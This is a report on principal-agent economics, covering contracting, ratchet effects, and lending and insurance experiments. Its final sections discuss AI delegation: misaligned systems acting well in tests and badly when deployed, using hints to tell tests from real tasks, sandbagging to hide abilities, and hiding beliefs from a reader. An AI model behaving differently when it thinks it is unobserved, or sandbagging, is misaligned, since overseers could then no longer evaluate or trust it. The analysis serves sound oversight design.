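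If the agent has no money to pay a fee, the principal keeps 64, and reading his cost is worth 3. Reading it is also worth 3 if he knows his cost before he signs, because an agent whose cost is 16 would lose money by paying the fee and so would refuse. The principal can charge for a rent only before the agent knows whether he will receive it.

A single fee can recover several rents. If the principal cannot see effort either, she has to offer a bonus of 40, which leaves the agent with 22 or 16 depending on his cost, or 19 on average. A fee of 19 then brings her back to 67, provided the agent is risk-neutral and can afford the fee.

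### Separating what he knew from what he learned

Most agents know something when they sign and learn more later, and what they know at signing helps to predict what they learn. Eső and Szentes (2017) prove in *Dynamic contracting* that the principal has to pay a rent only for what the agent knew at signing. They begin by splitting his later information into a predictable part and a new part. Suppose a roofer learns after signing that a job will cost him £65 per square metre. The new part is his rank among the roofers who might have signed with the same expectations. If 30 per cent of them would have found a lower cost, his rank is 0.3. His rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever he knew when he signed, so that knowledge does not help him predict it.

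A contract can set a rule for what the parties should do after each piece of news. If a principal who cannot see the news can get the agent to follow such a rule, she can do so at the same average cost as a principal who sees it. Eső and Szentes call this an irrelevance theorem. The theorem assumes that she can commit to the contract and that both sides value money in proportion to its amount.

In the example of the homeowner's price list, the roofer's cost per square metre was equally likely to be anything from £40 to £80. That figure is now the cost he expects when he signs, which varies with how much he minds the work. When he lifts the slates, he finds either sound battens, which reduce his cost by £10, or rotten ones, which raise it by £10. The two are equally likely whatever cost he expected. His expected cost is a hidden preference, and the state of the battens is hidden information.

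If the homeowner could read what the roofer found, she would order 13 square metres from a £60 roofer who found sound battens and 11 from one who found rotten battens. She can get the same result without reading his findings by letting him choose the area and paying him what the work is worth to her, less a deduction for each square metre. He pays her a fee when he signs. She offers a range of such contracts, including these three.

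| Cost he expects | Fee at signing | Deduction per square metre | Area if battens are sound | Area if they are rotten | His average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | £805 | £0 | 17 | 15 | £480 |
| £60 | £525 | £20 | 13 | 11 | £200 |
| £80 | £325 | £40 | 9 | 7 | £0 |

Each roofer does best with the contract meant for him. The £60 roofer, for example, would make £180 on average under either of the others. The profits are the same as under the original price list, so the roofers earn nothing extra from knowing about the battens. The homeowner keeps an average of £752 whether or not she can read what they found.

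She would gain £240 from reading the roofer's expected cost before he signed, as in the original example. If roofers had lifted the slates before signing, they would know their exact costs, and her best price list would leave her with about £679. Reading what they had found about the battens would bring her back to £752, a gain of £73.

The rent for early knowledge fades if that knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the roofer comes back every year, and half of any difference between his cost and the average carries over to the next year. When deciding how much work to order from a £60 roofer, the homeowner should add £20 to his cost in the first year, £10 in the second and £5 in the third. Eső and Szentes find the same pattern in a model of an investor and a private banker, where the distortions in the best contract fade over time.

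Sometimes the principal decides whether the agent learns at all. An earlier paper, *The One Who Controls the Information Appropriates Its Rents* (Eső and Szentes, 2003), gives the example of an army that has developed a vaccine and wants a drug company to produce it. The army's laboratory knows the vaccine's chemistry but cannot tell how it would affect the cost of mass production, which the company could work out if it had the data. In their model, the army should hand over all its data under the terms of the contract, and it then does as well as if it could work out the effect on costs itself.

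### When later information is worth reading after all

The theorem assumes a fixed decision rule, but a principal who can read may be able to use a better one. Suppose the state of the battens also affects the value of the work, so that each square metre is worth £30 more to the homeowner than she expected if they are rotten and £30 less if they are sound. She would now want 14 square metres from a £60 roofer if the battens are rotten and 10 if they are sound.

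She cannot get this without reading his beliefs. To stop a roofer with sound battens from claiming rot, she would have to let him make 14 × £20 = £280 more when the battens are sound. But a roofer with rotten battens could then claim that they were sound, do the smaller job at an extra cost of 10 × £20 = £200, and gain £80. Her best option is to order 12 square metres either way, which costs her £20 on average. Reading beliefs after signing therefore helps the principal when the same facts make the work both more expensive for the agent and more valuable to her.

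Fees also expose the agent to losses. The £80 roofer in the table breaks even on average, but he makes £80 if the battens are sound and loses £80 if they are rotten. If he could cancel and recover his fee after lifting the slates, he would do so whenever he found rot. European Union rules give consumers a similar right when they buy at a distance. *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2015) shows that a seller facing such a right does best with a static contract, which does not draw out the buyer's information in stages, as long as the buyer's outside options before and after signing do not differ too much. If the homeowner went back to a plain price list, she would keep £679, and reading what the roofer found would again be worth £73.

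The proof also relies on initial types that vary continuously. A second paper, *Ex post information rents in sequential screening* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2015), shows that with only a few initial types, the agent can earn a rent on later information by coordinating two lies. Suppose a roofer expects a cost of either £50 or £70 a square metre, and the condition of the battens can raise or lower it by £5. The homeowner wants 11.5 square metres from a £70 roofer if the battens are sound and 10.5 if they are rotten. If she can see the battens, a £50 roofer who claims to be a £70 one saves £20 a square metre on an average of 11 square metres, so she must leave him a rent of £220.

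If the homeowner cannot see the battens, the roofer can lie about them too. His cost is at most £55, below the £65 of a £70 roofer with sound battens. Once he has claimed to be a £70 roofer, he therefore does better to report sound battens every time and take the larger job. This raises his rent to £225. When expected costs vary continuously, the homeowner only has to deter each roofer from imitating others almost identical to him, and the extra gain from the second lie is negligible. Krähmer and Strausz conclude that with a few initial types, a principal should generally not let the agent learn everything.

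### Revealing a type and paying for it later

The homeowner's contracts work only if she keeps her word. Once a roofer has paid £525 for the middle contract, she knows he expects a cost of £60, and she could use that against him the next time she hires him. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, study what happens when the principal cannot promise not to use what she has learned.

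In the water company example, the regulator cannot see whether the pipes are sound or old. Her best one-year scheme costs her £98.2 million on average and leaves a manager with sound pipes a rent of £1.6 million. Suppose she regulates the company for two years and the pipes do not change. If she can commit to both years' terms in advance, she should offer the same scheme twice and ignore what she learned in the first year. She then spends £196.4 million on average over the two years.

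If the regulator cannot commit, a manager who reveals sound pipes in the first year will earn no rent in the second. If he instead claims the pipes are old, he makes 1.6 in the first year. The regulator then believes him and pays him 5 in the second year to reach a cost of 94, which leaves him another 3.2. He will therefore reveal sound pipes only if she pays him a rent of 4.8 in the first year, which brings her total spending to 196.8.

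Economists call this the ratchet effect, because good performance today leads to a harder target tomorrow. Laffont and Tirole mention a report that garment workers at Levi's hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

The regulator cannot solve the problem by paying even more for good performance. The 4.8 plus 5 for his effort comes to a payment of 9.8 for reaching a cost of 90. A manager with old pipes could reach 90 with effort worth exactly 9.8, so if she paid any more, he would do so, take the money and quit before the second year.

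Laffont and Tirole prove that with a continuous range of types, no first-year scheme gets every manager to reveal his type. Suppose one manager's pipes would cost £0.1 million less to run than another's. If he imitates the other manager in the first year, he loses almost nothing, because his effort was already close to the level that suited him best, and he gains £0.1 million in the second year. The regulator could reward good performance more steeply to stop him, but then managers with worse pipes would overstate their efficiency and leave. When the range of types is small, she does best to have almost all of them meet the same target, unless she uses a very complicated scheme. With a finite number of types, she may be able to separate them, but the closer together the types are, the more extreme her targets must be.

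Suppose the regulator cannot read the manager's beliefs in the first year, but both know that she will be able to in the second. Claiming in the first year that the pipes are old then gains him nothing in the second, so a first-year rent of 1.6 is enough. Her spending falls to 98.2 + 97 = 195.2, which is less than she would spend with full commitment and no belief reading. Compared with the case where she has neither, the whole saving comes in the first year, before she has read anything.

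The agent still has a reason to hide his preferences. Suppose the agent in the project example does two projects where the principal can see him work, and his effort cost is either 10 or 16, the same for both. If she offers him 10 for the first project, a low-cost agent who accepts makes nothing and shows that she can pay him 10 again. If refusing persuades her that his cost is 16, he makes 6 on the second project. She would have to offer him 16 for the first project to make up for that lost 6, but a high-cost agent would accept 16 too, so she wouldn't learn which type he is.

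The remedy is a promise that what the agent reveals in the first period will not affect his terms in the second. Laffont and Tirole explain that the principal often cannot make this promise, because one government cannot bind the next and a firm cannot describe in advance every task it will want done. A weaker promise may be enough. They report Baron and Besanko's result that a regulator bound only to treat the firm "fairly" in the second period can get different types to reveal themselves in the first. Salanie and Rey (1996) show in *On the Value of Commitment with Asymmetric Information* that a series of short contracts, each open to renegotiation, can be as efficient as a long contract that neither side would want to renegotiate.

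### Threats that an informed principal does not carry out

A principal who knows more may also find it harder to punish an agent. Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) shows that cheaper information about the agent's performance can weaken his incentives by making the principal's threats less credible.

Suppose an agent can hold a job for up to two years at a fixed wage. His only incentive to make an effort is the chance to keep the job for the second year, which is worth 50 to him. Half of all agents are able, and each agent knows whether he is. Able agents succeed with probability 0.8 if they make an effort and 0.4 if they do not. The others always fail. Success is worth 100 to the principal, and effort costs the agent 16. Nobody makes an effort in the second year because the job ends after that.

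If the principal sees only success or failure, she dismisses anyone who fails, since only one in six of them is able, compared with half of the possible replacements. An able agent works in the first year because effort raises his chance of keeping the job by 0.4, which is worth 20 to him. Before wages, the principal gets 40 on average in the first year and 28 in the second.

Suppose that at the end of the first year she can read what the agent believes about his own ability. She will keep every able agent, including those who failed. They know this, so they do not work in the first year. She chooses better people for the second year, which brings in 30 instead of 28, but the first year brings in only 20. Her total falls from 68 to 50.

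She could avoid the loss with a binding rule that anyone who fails must leave, whatever she learns about him. If no one would enforce that rule, she could make herself unable to read his beliefs until she has decided who stays. Crémer's title refers to this kind of distance. A later paper, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009), finds that cutting the flow of information between principal and agent can also strengthen the agent's incentives to reveal what he knows.

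More information can also make a principal too harsh. Zhu (2019) studies a principal who monitors the agent privately, so his pay depends on what she chooses to report. Some kinds of additional information would let her extract a lot of effort, but very inefficiently. She would like to promise not to do this, but nobody could check whether she kept that promise when reporting. She and the agent therefore agree at the start on a contract that limits her power to punish, and he works less than when she knew less. An outsider who could see the same information and verify her reports would help.

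The principal may also learn about her own situation. Bozzoli and Pommey (2026), in *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard*, consider a project owner who finds out, after the agent has done his work, how much she would gain by ending the relationship. If she can leave whenever she likes, the agent has less reason to make the effort, so she has to promise to restrict when she can end the contract.

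### Judging the agent by his choices

The principal can also lose by watching what the agent does. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) shows that she can be better off seeing only the consequences of the agent's action.

Prat's example can be adapted to a fund manager who must buy one of two shares, A or B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Half the managers are good. A good manager always recognises when A is better, but can only guess when B is better. A bad manager guesses every time. Managers do not know whether they are good, and each wants his client to think that he is.

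Suppose the client sees which share her manager bought and later learns which was better. If managers followed their own judgement, a client whose manager bought A would put the chance that he is good at 2/3 if A turned out better and 1/2 if B did. If he bought B, she would put it at 1/2 if B turned out better and at zero if A did, because a good manager always buys A when A is better. Buying A therefore makes a manager look at least as good as buying B, whichever share turns out better. So all managers buy A, they choose correctly half the time, and the client learns nothing about them.

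If the client sees only whether the choice was right, a manager improves his reputation by being right as often as he can, so he follows his own judgement and is right five times in eight. Her estimate of the probability that he is good rises to 3/5 after a correct choice and falls to 2/5 after a wrong one.

Watching is harmless if neither choice is much stronger evidence of ability than the other. In this example, managers would follow their judgement when watched if a good manager could recognise B at least three times in four. Otherwise, the client should promise not to look at what the manager buys. Prat points out that this promise is hard to keep, because the client gains most from looking afterwards when she most needs to have promised not to look.

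A temporary promise not to look at an agent's decision can help when its consequences take time to appear. Only fear of failure keeps the agent from following the crowd, so revealing his decision before anyone can judge the result removes that deterrent. Prat notes that more than 30 countries have open-government laws that allow some secrecy while a decision is in progress. In Sweden, citizens cannot obtain information about a public decision until the authorities have implemented it. Prat also cites a finding that American pension funds earned lower returns than mutual funds, although professional investors watched the pension funds more closely. This fits the theory, but other differences between the funds could also explain it.

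A client who could read the manager's belief about the shares would do better than one who saw only his results. She could buy the share he thought was better, be right five times in eight, and learn more about his ability by comparing his belief with what happened. Neither his purchases nor his reports could mislead her, but he could still influence his own beliefs by choosing what to investigate.

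### Agents who would rather not know

An agent whose principal can read his beliefs might try to hide them, as an AI system might learn to do if its developers trained it against a belief reader. He could protect himself more simply by not learning anything she could use against him.

In the earlier example of easy and hard jobs, only the hard ones need the agent's effort, which costs him 16. Suppose he can now find out which kind of job he has, at a cost of 2.

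If the principal cannot read the agent's beliefs, she can set a bonus of 25 in advance. If he learns what kind of job he has and works only on hard ones, he makes 10 after paying for the information. He would also make 10 by staying ignorant and idle, so the bonus is just enough to make him learn. The principal keeps 0.8 × 75 = 60.

If she can read his beliefs and sets the bonus afterwards, she will offer 20 when he knows the job is hard and nothing when he knows it is easy. Either way, his pay only covers his effort, so he loses the 2 he spent finding out. If he does not find out, she reads that he is unsure and offers the bonus of 40 that an uninformed agent needs, which gives him a rent of 16. He therefore chooses to stay ignorant, and she keeps only 48.

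| What the principal does | Does he find out? | She keeps | He makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not read, sets the bonus in advance | Yes | 60 | 10 |
| Reads, then sets the bonus | No | 48 | 16 |
| Promises terms, then reads | Yes | 70 | 0 |

The last row shows what she could do if she could commit. Before he decides whether to learn which kind of job he has, she promises to pay him 2 if she reads that he knows, plus a bonus of 20 for success on a hard job, and nothing if she reads that he does not know. He is then willing to find out, and she keeps all the gain. The promise has to cover both cases, because he will stay ignorant if he expects her to relent and offer an ignorant agent 40.

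An agent may also learn less because he suspects that the principal already knows the answer. de Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, study a manager who asks a worker to research a project and may already have information about it. The worker benefits only if the project goes ahead, which requires an accurate estimate. Suppose his research would raise the chance that it goes ahead from 0.5 to 0.9 if the manager knows nothing, but only from 0.8 to 0.9 if she is informed. If the project is worth 50 to him and the research costs him 10, he will do the research only if he believes she knows nothing. If he thinks the probability that she is informed is above two-thirds, he will not do it even when she truthfully says that she knows nothing.

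A principal who has already read one agent's beliefs puts the next agent in this worker's position. Telling him what she has read would save him from repeating the work but might also persuade him that little remains to be found. De Bettignies and Zabojnik find that an informed manager therefore sometimes pretends to know nothing. Workers come to expect this and work less hard even when a manager is uninformed. A manager who could commit in advance to a policy on sharing would share more often, though not always everything. De Bettignies and Zabojnik give the example of "open book" firms, which show employees their financial records as a matter of policy, so workers there have less reason to suspect that a manager is withholding something.

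## Measuring the three problems in credit and insurance markets

Suppose a lender randomly quotes some customers a high interest rate and others a low one, and 20 per cent of borrowers default at the high rate and 12 per cent at the low rate. The high rate may have put off safer borrowers, given borrowers less reason to work at repaying, or both. To separate these effects, the lender can charge a third group the low rate after they have accepted the high one. Suppose 16 per cent of this group default. The fall from 20 to 16 per cent must come from how people behave once they have the loan, because this group agreed to the same terms as the borrowers who pay the high rate. The remaining gap, from 16 to 12 per cent, must come from who chose to borrow, because this group pays the same rate as the borrowers who were quoted the low one.

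### Surprising borrowers with a lower rate

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, ran this experiment with a South African lender that made small loans at about 200 per cent interest a year. In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records and offered each a random rate, within limits set by the client's risk category. About 5,000 applied and 4,348 got a loan. Loan officers decided whom to approve and how much to lend without seeing the experimental rates. The software then showed 41 per cent of the borrowers a lower rate.

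After the paperwork was complete, a third randomization let 47 per cent of clients keep their low rate on any new loan for a year if they stayed in good standing. Clients learned of this only then, so it raised the reward for repaying without changing who had borrowed or what the current loan cost. Any effect on default therefore measures hidden action.

Borrowers who were promised cheap future loans defaulted 13 to 21 per cent less than average, depending on the measure of default. The average share of months in arrears was 22 per cent, and the promise cut it by 2.8 percentage points. A lower rate on the current loan had a much weaker effect, which was marginally significant on only one measure. The quoted rate, which tests for selection, had no statistically significant effect on any measure.

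Karlan and Zinman describe this as strong evidence of moral hazard and weaker evidence of hidden information. Selection may still have mattered. Each extra percentage point on the quoted monthly rate was associated with a half-point rise in the share of debt past due. A difference of 3.5 points in the quoted rate, equal to the average monthly discount, would imply a rise of about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the 1.9-point reduction produced by the promise. The estimate is not small, but it is too imprecise to rule out zero. Selection was also harder to detect in this sample because the company already knew from past dealings that these clients repaid. The company also wrote to 3,000 people it had not dealt with before, but only one of them borrowed.

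A more important limit for this report is that Karlan and Zinman's category of hidden information includes everything that affects who accepts the loan. A borrower may accept a high rate because he knows his plans are risky, or because he does not expect to put much effort into repaying. The experiment found that effort responds to incentives, so it cannot separate these two reasons. Their effects may even cancel out, making the quoted rate appear to have no effect. Expected effort also depends partly on how much a borrower minds effort, which is a preference. The design therefore separates hidden action from the borrower's type, but it does not separate the beliefs and preferences that make up that type.

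### A loan secured on the lights

*Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021) used a similar design in Uganda. The lender, Fenix International, sold home solar systems that it could switch off remotely. It offered customers who had paid for their systems a loan of about $81 for school fees. Fenix offered one group a secured loan, under which it would lock a customer's system whenever the customer fell behind, and offered a second group an unsecured loan. A third group accepted the secured loan and then learned that Fenix would not use the lock.

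The threat of losing the lights put some people off, so only 44 per cent took the secured loan, compared with 51 per cent for the unsecured one. On average, borrowers repaid 62 per cent of an unsecured loan and 11 percentage points more of a secured one. About 7 points of that increase came from the incentive to repay, and about 4 came from the change in who borrowed. Securing the loan also raised the share of households that repaid in full by 19 points. The published version of *Digital Collateral* reports a 49-point increase in the lender's rate of return.

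Despite this gain, the median household with a secured loan spent 50 of the first 200 days locked out of its own electricity, which did not directly benefit the lender. The selection effect also still mixes beliefs and preferences. A household might refuse the secured loan because it expects to run short of money or because it particularly values having light.

The split between behaviour and selection depends on which term of the contract the experimenters vary. Gertler and colleagues contrast their result in Uganda with an experiment in rural Kenya, where Jack and colleagues cut the deposit on a water tank from 25 to 4 per cent. Default rose modestly, and Jack and colleagues attribute almost all of the rise to selection. Every borrower in the Kenyan experiment faced repossession, whatever the deposit, so the incentive to repay changed much less than in Uganda.

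### When beliefs and caution cancel out

Insurers face the same mixture of problems. In *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection in Private Health Insurance*, Powell and Goldman studied a large firm that introduced new health plans for its staff. People in the most generous plan spent more than those in the least generous, and Powell and Goldman attribute 53 per cent of the difference to moral hazard and the rest to selection. That selection could again reflect what people knew about their health or how much they wanted insurance.

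Finkelstein and McGarry (2006), in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, come closest to separating hidden information from hidden preferences. They studied American insurance for long-term care, such as a stay in a nursing home. Their data come from a survey that asked people to estimate their chance, from 0 to 100, of moving to a nursing home within five years. Later rounds recorded who had moved. The sample had 5,072 people with an average age of 78. In 1995, 11 per cent of them had the insurance, and 16 per cent entered a nursing home by 2000.

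Insurers already predict the risk of entering a nursing home from age, sex and health, so Finkelstein and McGarry reproduced the industry's forecast for each person and tested whether people knew anything more. Among people with the same forecast, those who rated their chances of entering a home 10 percentage points higher were 0.4 points more likely to enter one and 1 point more likely to have insurance. People therefore had some private information about their risk, and it was related to whether they bought insurance.

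The usual test for private information, which checks whether people with more insurance suffer more of the insured event, would have missed this. Insured people were about 2 percentage points less likely to enter a nursing home than uninsured people with the same forecast, though the difference was not statistically significant. Finkelstein and McGarry suggest that some people buy insurance because they are cautious, and that cautious people are less likely to need care. People who always wore a seat belt were 5 percentage points more likely to have insurance and 3 points less likely to enter a nursing home. The same pattern held for people who had more of the recommended flu jabs and health checks, and for the wealthy. Insurers did not use any of these facts to set prices.

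A made-up example shows how the two can cancel out. Suppose an insurer sees four equally large groups as identical.

| Group | Share who buy insurance | Share who enter a home |
|---|---|---|
| Expects to need care, cautious | 40% | 20% |
| Expects to need care, not cautious | 20% | 30% |
| Does not expect to need care, cautious | 20% | 10% |
| Does not expect to need care, not cautious | 0% | 20% |

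Twenty per cent of both buyers and non-buyers of the insurance enter a nursing home. The insurer might conclude that her customers have no private information about their risk.

If the insurer can observe people's beliefs, she can look only at those who expect to need care. In this group, 23 per cent of buyers enter a nursing home, compared with 26 per cent of non-buyers. The buyers are now better risks than the non-buyers because the two differ only in caution. She can charge this group more than people who do not expect to need care, but its cautious buyers still pay the same premium as buyers whose risk is 50 per cent higher.

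The example assumes that people's beliefs about their risk do not fully reflect their own caution. If they did, a cautious person would already have lowered his estimate, and the insurer could learn everything about his risk from it. The survey suggests that people do not make this adjustment, since those who took more preventive care tended to overestimate their chances of entering a nursing home.

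The evidence has several weak points. Almost half the sample put their chances of entering a nursing home at zero, and 14 per cent put them at 50 per cent, so the answers are a rough guide to what people believed. Someone with insurance may also expect to enter a home because the insurance would pay for it, which would be moral hazard rather than prior knowledge. Finkelstein and McGarry doubt that this explains everything, because other research finds that price has little effect on demand for nursing homes, but they cannot rule it out. Wealth is an imperfect sign of preference. Medicaid, the public programme for the poor, pays for care once people have used up their savings, so poorer people have less reason to insure. When Finkelstein and McGarry control for everything on insurers' application forms instead of the forecast alone, wealth, preventive care and seat-belt use no longer have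 a statistically significant link with entering a home.

Preferences need not offset beliefs in other markets. Finkelstein and McGarry point out that cautious people may live longer, which is good for companies that sell them life insurance but bad for those that sell them annuities. For car insurance, they cite Cohen and Einav's finding that the drivers who most dislike risk are also more dangerous, so preferences and beliefs reinforce each other.

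### Watching drivers

An insurer can also observe the action. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a large American car insurer that invited new customers to plug a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, speed, night driving and harsh braking, and drivers with good scores got lower premiums afterwards. The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

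Jin and Vasserman measured the effect of monitoring on behaviour by comparing each monitored driver's claims during and after monitoring, then subtracting the change over the same period among drivers who had not volunteered. Drivers were about 30 per cent safer while the device was in the car. This change in behaviour accounts for 64 per cent of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers. The other 36 per cent is sorting, because the volunteers were already safer drivers in ways the insurer had been unable to see. In the six months after returning the device, a driver whose monitoring score was one standard deviation worse than average had 29 per cent more claims.

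Jin and Vasserman then used a model of drivers' choices to estimate that the programme added $13.30 in value a year per driver in the market. It would have added only $4.80 if monitoring had not made anyone drive more safely. The insurer gained $7.90 and drivers gained $11.60, while competitors lost $6.20.

Only about 15 per cent of eligible customers took part. In the model, the average driver would need to expect a gain of $93 to accept monitoring, and riskier drivers disliked it more. If nobody minded being watched, the safest drivers would all volunteer, the insurer would raise the price for everyone else, the next safest would then volunteer, and so on until a refusal proved that a driver was dangerous. Many safe drivers also dislike being watched, and this hidden preference makes a refusal much weaker evidence of a driver's hidden risk.

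These findings apply to drivers who volunteered. Drivers who refused might have changed their habits less, so the 30 per cent figure may be too high for drivers in general.

Claims may also be a poor measure of how carefully people drive. Jin (2023), in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, used phone sensors to detect when drivers for a ride company were holding their phones, which makes accidents more likely. Drivers held their phones only slightly less in the rain, when it was more dangerous, and there was no detectable change when new state rules reduced their insurance. A single text message warning them about phone use reduced it by a third on the first day and by 15 per cent after a month. The message also mentioned that complaints from passengers could lead to suspension, but drivers used their phones less even with no passenger in the car. Jin concludes that drivers were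 not paying attention to the risk, and that studies based on claims may partly measure how willing people are to report an accident.

### Finding which problem remains

None of these studies told a principal what the agents believed and then measured how much of the three problems remained, but an analyst could do this by combining their methods. In the lender's experiment, 20, 16 or 12 per cent of borrowers defaulted, depending on the rates she quoted and charged. Suppose she also knows how likely each borrower thinks he is to keep his job. She can then recalculate each default rate as if all three groups had the same mix of beliefs as the borrowers quoted the low rate.

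| Rate quoted | Rate charged | Default | Default with the same mix of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 20% | 17% |
| High | Low | 16% | 13% |
| Low | Low | 12% | 12% |

The gap due to who borrowed has fallen from 4 points to 1, so 3 points came from previously hidden information that the lender can now see. The remaining point comes from borrowers who hold the same beliefs but respond differently to the quoted rate, which suggests hidden preferences. Because the gap due to behaviour is still 4 points, she would do better to reward repayment, as the South African company did by promising cheap future loans, than to spend more on sorting applicants.

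She should check the last point before attributing it to preference. If she measures beliefs as roughly as the nursing-home survey did, some of it will be information she failed to measure. More accurate measurement would shrink that part but not the part due to real differences in preference. A gap of zero would not rule out such differences, since two preferences can offset each other, as belief and caution did among the elderly. She can look for offsetting preferences by testing whether a trait she does not use in setting terms, like wearing a seat belt, predicts both who borrows and who defaults among people with the same beliefs.

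The behaviour gap measures only how much borrowers respond to the interest rate. The ride company's drivers hardly responded to risk but still drove dangerously. Finding that kind of problem requires observing the action itself or testing whether a warning changes it.

The researcher also cannot keep repeating the experiment on the same people. Once borrowers expect the rate to fall after they sign, some will accept a high quoted rate that they would refuse to pay, and the comparison will no longer separate who borrows from how they behave.

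## Handling an agent that cannot be paid

Bonuses, fees and fines work only on an agent who cares about money. Frankel points out that a devoted teacher would ignore a bonus and do what is best for her students, while an apathetic one would put the bonus ahead of her students. A school that does not know which kind of teacher it has cannot predict what a bonus will do. An AI system may not care about money at all. The principal can still test such an agent before relying on it and limit what it is free to do.

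### Tests that look like the real task

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a principal who wants an AI system to perform a task but does not know whether it is aligned, meaning it shares her aims. She cannot restrict its options or punish it, so her only choice is whether to deploy it. If she does, she gains *G* when it acts well and loses 1 when it acts badly. An aligned system has the same payoffs as she does. A misaligned one gains *R* from acting badly and loses 1 from acting well. If she does not deploy the system, both get zero.

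A test is useless if the system can recognise it, because a misaligned system will act well in the test and badly afterwards. So the principal makes the tests look like the real task and wipes the system's memory after each one. The system knows how many tests there are but not whether it is in one, so it has to act well with the same probability, *p*, in every test and in the real task.

Suppose *G* is 2, *R* is 3, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the system is misaligned. If the principal deploys it without testing, she gets 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 on average. If she instead runs one test and deploys the system only if it acts well, a misaligned system passes with probability *p* and then expects a payoff of 3(1 − *p*) − *p*. Its average payoff is therefore *p*(3 − 4*p*), which is highest when *p* is 3/8. The misaligned system fails the test five times in eight, which Chen and colleagues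 call the screening effect. If it passes, it still acts well three times in eight once deployed, which they call the disciplining effect. The principal's average payoff rises to about 1.61.

If she runs ten tests and requires good behaviour in all of them, a misaligned system acts well in any one test 68 per cent of the time but passes all ten only 2 per cent of the time. With enough tests, she deploys almost no misaligned systems, and her payoff approaches the payoff from perfect screening, (1 − π)*G*, where π is the probability of misalignment. In the example this is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

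She can do better by being less strict. A misaligned system gains from being deployed if it acts well at most *R*/(*R* + 1) of the time, which is three-quarters here. The principal gains from deploying it if it acts well at least 1/(*G* + 1) of the time, which is one-third. Both gain at any probability between these two limits. Such a range exists only if *R* is greater than 1/*G*. If *R* were 0.4 instead of 3, a misaligned system would accept acting well at most 29 per cent of the time, which is less than the one-third the principal needs, so she could do no better than screen it out.

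When the range exists, the most she can get is the payoff from maximal disciplining:

(1 − π)*G* + π[*RG*/(*R* + 1) − 1/(*R* + 1)].

In the example, this is 1.6 + 0.2 × (1.5 − 0.25) = 1.85. She can get close to 1.85 by running many tests and setting the pass mark a little below three-quarters. With 100 tests and a pass mark of 60, a misaligned system does best to act well about 63 per cent of the time. It then passes about three times in four, and her average payoff is about 1.74, compared with 1.6 if she read the system's preferences and deployed it only if it was aligned.

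### Broken promises and hints

Disciplining depends on commitment. After the 100 tests, the principal would gain by deploying even a misaligned system that failed, because she knows it would act well 63 per cent of the time. If the system expects this, it has no reason to act well. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment she can get no more than the perfect-screening payoff of 1.6. In equilibrium, a misaligned system acts well a third of the time, so its expected value to her is zero. With these numbers, a single test is enough. She deploys every system that passes and one in thirteen of those that fail.

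If she cannot wipe the system's memory, she can keep the system uncertain by drawing the number of tests at random. With commitment and enough tests, she can still get close to 1.85. Without commitment, the tests do not help and she gets only 1.4. A misaligned system would act badly at the last point where she might deploy it, and its good behaviour before then would not make her more confident that it was aligned.

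The system may also pick up hints about which task is real. Suppose a clue appears in every real task but in only one test in ten. A misaligned system can then safely act well whenever the clue is missing. It passes ten tests 35 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent. Running 100 tests lowers the pass rate to about 3 per cent. If the clue never appeared in tests, a misaligned system would pass them all. Chen and colleagues prove that a principal who can commit can still approach perfect screening, provided that every hint the system might see has some minimum chance of appearing in each test. They do not prove the same for maximal disciplining.

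Chen and colleagues assume that the principal cannot observe the system's beliefs. If she could, she would see that the system takes the clue as a sign of a real task, and she could plant the clue in every test. A misaligned system's chance of passing ten tests would then fall back to 2 per cent. Reading the system's beliefs would thus help her design tests that reveal its preferences, though the beliefs alone would not reveal them.

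In practice, an agent may pick up on hints that it is being tested. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, cite evidence that leading AI models can tell evaluations from real use with accuracy well above chance. They add that Anthropic's Opus 5 can do this when asked, although in more realistic tests it rarely says that it believes it is being tested. The method also needs a task that the principal can simulate and mark. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mathematical proof is easy to mark, while long-term planning may be hard both to simulate and to judge.

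### Using tests to set limits

A principal can use test results to decide whether to deploy a system and how much freedom to give it. Bergemann and colleagues study systems that can hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging) but cannot fake an ability they lack.

Suppose an AI system replaces the teacher in the grading example, and its bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. As before, the school would like to cap grades at 0.9 if the bias is 0.1 and at 0.7 if it is 0.3. Suppose also that one of the two possible systems is more capable than the other, though both can give any grade the caps allow.

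If the more capable system is the less biased one, the school can offer the cap of 0.9 to any system that passes a hard test. The less biased system has an incentive to pass, and the more biased one can't. The school gets the same result as if it had known each system's bias. But if the more capable system is the more biased one, the school would want to give the tighter cap to the system that passes, so that system would fail on purpose. The school can then do no better than use a single cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for systems whose bias steadily falls or rises with capability.

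They also compare reducing a system's average bias with knowing its bias more precisely. They call this precision "interpretability", although it concerns the system's preferences, not its beliefs about the state. Precision is more valuable when the average bias is small. If training produced a bias of exactly 0.1 instead of either 0 or 0.2, the school's loss under the best cap would fall from 0.0154 to 0.0087. If it produced exactly 0.2 instead of either 0.1 or 0.3, the loss would fall only from 0.0332 to 0.0293.

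### Limiting what an AI system can use

When the AI system only gives advice, the principal can limit its influence by limiting the data it works with. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses a treatment that helps some patients and harms others. Suppose a doctor knows that it would help 40 per cent of her patients, but not which ones. She gains 1 for each patient she treats who is helped, loses 1 for each who is harmed, and gets nothing for those she does not treat. With no further information, she treats nobody.

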